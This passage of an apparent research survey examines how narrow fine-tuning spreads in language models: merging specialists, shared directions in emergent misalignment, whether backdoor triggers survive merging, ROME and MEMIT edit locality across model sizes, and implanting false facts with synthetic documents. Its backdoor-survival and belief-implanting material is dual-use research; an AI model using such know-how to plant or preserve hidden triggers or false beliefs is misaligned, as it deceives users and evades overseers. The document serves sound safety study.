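With perfect weight disentanglement, merging would not change outputs on inputs outside the specialists' tasks. The better performance that Yadav and colleagues found on unseen tasks therefore shows that separation was incomplete. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that merges of assorted public models often had better general abilities than both the original model and the best single model in the merge. The specialists had probably all learned something generally useful, such as how to follow instructions.

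Averaging strengthens whatever the specialists share. Suppose that eight task vectors have equal lengths and every pair has a cosine of 0.08, about the level found for the reinforcement learning specialists. Each vector then consists of a part common to all eight, with 8% of its squared length, and a separate part with the other 92%. The average keeps the common part whole, but the separate parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. The common part's share of the squared length rises to

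0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92/8) = 41%.

This may explain much of why Wang, Gu and colleagues succeeded in merging nine specialists, since each contributed only about a ninth of its own task vector. In their theory, the loss from merging very many specialists depends only on the average task vector. Their specialists all learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so they probably shared a style of reasoning. A larger model could do well in such a test because it learns the shared part better, even if its separate parts interfere with each other as much as a smaller model's do.

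Harmful behaviors can also share a common part. Nadaf cites work by Arturi and colleagues (2025) on shared parameter subspaces in emergent misalignment, where different harmful fine-tunings change the weights along some of the same directions. These directions are the counterpart in the weights of the persona features found in activations. Merging two models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice could strengthen the general misbehavior while weakening what is specific to each kind.

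*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that when a model was fine-tuned on misaligned answers in one domain of a synthetic dataset, the misalignment spread further to other domains on tasks the model had already learned well. This may be because a model handles a well-learned task with the same computations in every domain. Larger models learn more tasks well, so misalignment might spread further in them, but the comparison covers only six tasks and doesn't vary model size.

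### What happens to a trigger

Merging can preserve or weaken a backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies of image and text classifiers in which backdoors survived merging. *BadJudge* (2025), which concerns language models that grade other models' answers, describes merging as a defense that dilutes the backdoor when the compromised model has a small enough weight in the merge.

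The toy model of fine-tuning from earlier shows how both outcomes are possible. Suppose the log-odds of bad behavior start at −7, and halving a task vector in a merge also halves the shift it causes in those log-odds. A backdoor that raises them by 8 fires on 73% of triggered prompts before merging and 4.7% afterwards. One that raises them by 14 fires on 99.9% before and 50% afterwards. A larger model that learned its backdoor more strongly would therefore keep more of it through a merge, even if the backdoor fired no less often without the trigger.

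## How far edits to single facts spread in models of different sizes

Model editing changes one fact in a trained model and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. It is a small, controlled case of narrow learning, because the experimenter knows exactly what should change. Suppose a model gives French as the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux, and an edit changes this to English. The edited model should also give English when someone rewords the question, but it should still give French for Montesquieu.

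Researchers usually score edits in three ways, which *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines much as follows:

- **Efficacy**, or reliability, is the share of edited questions that get the new answer.
- **Generalization** is the share of reworded questions that get the new answer.
- **Locality**, or specificity, is the degree to which the edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

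When the unrelated questions concern similar subjects, locality is the counterpart of near-trigger accuracy.

### How a rank-one edit works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an editing method called ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact by scrambling the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restoring the model's internal activations one at a time to see which brought back "Seattle". Feed-forward networks in the middle layers had the largest effect at the last token of the subject's name.

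ROME treats one weight matrix W in such a network as a memory. The network represents the subject as a vector k, called the key, and the matrix turns it into another vector Wk, the value, which carries what the model knows about the subject. To edit a fact, ROME takes the subject's key k\* and searches for a value v\* that would make the model give the new answer. It then replaces W with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

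The edit changes the subject's value by v\* − Wk\*, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C is the average of kkᵀ over many keys from ordinary text, so it records which directions keys commonly use. Its inverse, C⁻¹, gives those directions less weight. Of all the changes to W that give the subject its new value, this one disturbs the stored values least, measured by squared error.

For any other key k, the output of the layer changes by

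W′k − Wk = p · (v\* − Wk\*), where p = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The fraction p measures spillover as the share of the edit that a subject receives. It is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a subject the edit does not affect.

For example, let k\* be (1, 1) and let another subject's key be (1, 0). If C is the identity matrix, p is 1/2. If the first entry is typically three times as large as the second in ordinary text, C might have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and p falls to (1/9) / (1/9 + 1) = 0.1. It falls because the edit now relies mostly on the second entry, which distinguishes the two subjects.

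This suggests edits should leak less in larger models, whose keys are longer. Keys have 6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 16,384 in GPT-J, which has 6 billion. By the 1/√*d* rule, the typical overlap between unrelated keys would fall from about 0.0125 to 0.008. But this prediction covers only one layer's output for unrelated subjects. Similar subjects may have similar keys at any size, and a small change in one layer may or may not alter the final answer.

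### Whether keys overlap less in larger models

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, calculated p for every pair among 128 subjects. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, the values were generally more concentrated around zero in larger models, as the conjecture requires. However, a model's family can matter more than its size, since the Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, had more overlap by the same measure than much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models.

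The measure used, kurtosis, is high when most values lie near the average and a few lie far from it. Doubling every overlap would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't show how much an average edit affects other subjects. In the larger models, a few pairs of closely related subjects still overlapped heavily. In GPT-J's first layer, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so editing one man's native language there would change the other's too. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also had a p of 1.00. ROME normally edits a later layer, where different pairs may overlap, but these cases show that a larger model doesn't necessarily separate the subjects that are easiest to confuse.

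### Locality after a single edit

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. Each comes with questions about neighboring subjects that have the same true answer. The neighborhood score is the fraction of these questions on which the model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false one after the edit.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used these questions to test ROME on models of three sizes. They also made a harder version that states the edited fact first, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives the neighborhood scores.

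| Model | Plain question, unedited | Plain question, edited | Edit stated first, unedited | Edit stated first, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, 355M | 75% | 72% | 46% | 11% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 78% | 76% | 52% | 14% |
| GPT-J, 6B | 83% | 79% | 63% | 33% |

On plain questions, the edit lowered scores by 2 to 4 points at every size, and the largest model lost the most. When the edit was stated before the question, GPT-J kept about half of its original score, while the smaller models kept about a quarter. This could be a benefit of size, but the unedited GPT-J was also better at ignoring the misleading statement. Partly for this reason, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues consider the evidence for a size effect preliminary.

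KL divergence measures how far an edit shifts a model's next-token probabilities. On plain questions, a ROME edit shifted them about twice as far in GPT-J as in either GPT-2 model. When the prompt stated the edit first, the shift was only about half as large in GPT-J as in GPT-2 XL. So the same edits seem to spread more or less in the larger model, depending on the prompt.

The editing method also changes the trend. From the neighborhood scores that Meng and colleagues report, one can calculate how many points each method cost:

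| Method | Points lost, GPT-2 XL | Points lost, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| MEND, a separate network that predicts the weight changes | 40.2 | 29.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 37.7 | 72.7 |

GPT-J, the larger model, did better than GPT-2 XL with two methods and worse with the other two. Some of this difference comes from the settings, because the limit on each weight's change was ten times tighter in GPT-J, and ordinary fine-tuning changed a much later layer there. ROME's edits also carried over to paraphrases slightly more often in GPT-J (99.1%, compared with 96.4%), so ROME's extra leakage in that model may come partly from stronger edits.

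### Many edits and newer models

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts thousands together and spreads the changes over several layers. After 10,000 edits, the neighborhood score fell by 9.8 points in GPT-J and 10.8 points in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. The larger model's edits therefore had no better locality, even though it gave the new answer to fewer paraphrases (82.2%, compared with 88.6% for GPT-J).

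More recent evaluations show large differences between models of similar size. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, used MEMIT to insert 2,000 facts from each of two datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE. They then measured the KL divergence on questions that the edits should not have affected:

| Model | Drift after CounterFact edits | Drift after ZsRE edits |
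|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3, 8B | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.00 | 4.78 |

Llama-3 drifted less than the much smaller GPT-2 XL, but Qwen2.5, which is nearly the same size as Llama-3, drifted more, so no trend with size could explain these results.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) includes a similar contrast between two small models. After fine-tuning on CounterFact facts, GPT-2 XL scored 77.6% on locality and 58.3% on generalization, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.8% and 86.3%. The edits spread further in Qwen3, both where they should have and where they shouldn't have, so a locality score is hard to interpret without the generalization score.

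Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of sizes within one family in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. They fine-tuned a single matrix in Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters to insert 1,000 facts. Efficacy was about 99% at every size, but success on paraphrases fell from 83.4% in the 7B model to between 65% and 68% in the 72B model. The larger models apparently learned the facts more narrowly, which made the edits worse, because a reworded question should get the same answer.

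The choice of layer may explain some of that decline. The team searched for the best layer in the 7B model, then used either the same layer or one at the same relative depth in the larger models. They also found little change in general abilities such as mathematics and translation, but those tests don't measure the effect on neighboring facts. Asking the edited models CounterFact's neighborhood questions would be a much better test of how locality varies with model size than any of the comparisons above.

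### What locality scores miss

The neighborhood score compares only two answers, so it doesn't register a switch to a third, equally wrong answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues made the weight that MEMIT gives to preserving other facts 10,000 times smaller in Llama-3-8B. The neighborhood score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, but the share of questions on which the model's most probable next token matched the unedited model's fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. A comparison across model sizes that uses only the neighborhood score could miss a difference this large.

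Questions on random topics are even less sensitive. On ZsRE, Meng and colleagues found almost the same specificity for every editing method in GPT-2 XL, including methods that did badly on CounterFact's neighboring subjects. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports the same problem with the knowledge test MMLU. Most edited models performed much like the original on its questions, but questions written to test locality separated the methods more clearly.

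Some spread is also correct. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond, which fits the new fact. But ROME doesn't carry an edit over to the reversed statement. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged. An edit can therefore get a high locality score partly because it doesn't change related facts that should change too.

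Free-form text can reveal other damage. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of a video game, Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The edit was supposed to change only the developer, but the model also described the game as a different kind of thing. Meng and colleagues observe that GPT-J, the larger model, tends to avoid this better than GPT-2 XL, though they present only a few examples.

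### Damage from successive edits

Small amounts of spillover can add up over many edits. Each edit adds a fraction of its change to every other subject's value. If these fractions are typically about 0.01, and the changes are equally large and point in unrelated directions, 10,000 edits produce a total of about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which is as large as a full edit. Halving the spillover from each edit would allow four times as many edits before the same damage occurred. Even a modest reduction in spillover could therefore be valuable in a repeatedly edited model.

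ROME worked well on GPT-J for about 10 edits but was already deteriorating at 32. After 10,000, its efficacy, generalization and neighborhood scores were all close to 50%, the score expected from a random preference between the old and new answers. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), GPT-J's neighborhood score also fell continuously with successive edits, and MEMIT forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

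Newer models have the same problem. *ALOE* (2026) tested sequences of up to 1,301 edits. On Qwen3-8B, ROME's locality was at most 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's own method kept locality at 0.98 or higher on every model, but its edits carried over to only 22 to 47% of paraphrases. So high locality after many edits may come partly from learning each fact too literally.

The training procedure can prevent much of this interference without a larger model. When Yang and colleagues taught 1,000 facts one after another to Llama-3-8B, the model retained 75.3% of them. Repeated passes through the whole set raised this to 99.7%. They also found that 3,000 ZsRE edits with MEMIT damaged Llama-3's general abilities far more than Qwen2.5's. In tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues, however, Qwen2.5 drifted more than Llama-3. The two studies applied the edits differently and measured different kinds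 of damage, so even the ranking of two models of similar size depends on the test.

### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Researchers can also change a fact by fine-tuning the model on generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the new version as true. This resembles ordinary training more than a ROME edit does, because gradient descent determines how the weights change. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models learned a false fact better when the documents stated it directly and agreed with one another. Realistic writing mattered much less.

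Such training can also affect more of the model's internal state than necessary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training models on false facts about topics such as baking and Roman concrete biased their activations toward those facts. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias, much as benign examples can limit how far misalignment spreads.

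A model's belief in an implanted fact can also depend on a condition. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), each training document followed a system prompt that stated its false fact inside a special tag. After training, the model believed facts in the tag more firmly than facts stated in an ordinary prompt. But the belief was weaker than after standard document training and did not hold up when a user pushed back over several turns.

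### How far an edit resembles a trigger

An edit and a trigger both require a model to change its behavior on one input but not on similar ones. The plain CounterFact questions are like prompts with a wrong trigger, because they ask about a subject that resembles the edited one. If a larger model represented the two subjects more distinctly, it could also distinguish similar triggers better.

The analogy is weaker when the prompt mentions the edited subject. A trigger is supposed to change how the model responds to the rest of the prompt, but an edit about Danielle Darrieux should not affect a question about Montesquieu, even if the prompt mentions both. When Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues stated the edit first and the model then gave the wrong language for Montesquieu, the edit had failed because it affected the rest of the prompt, as a trigger would.

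ROME edits and trained triggers also differ in how the model acquires the condition. ROME's formula uses keys that the model already has, so the edit's locality depends on how well those keys separate one subject from another. With a trigger, training determines which features the model relies on, so less overlap between keys in a larger model would not guarantee a precise condition.
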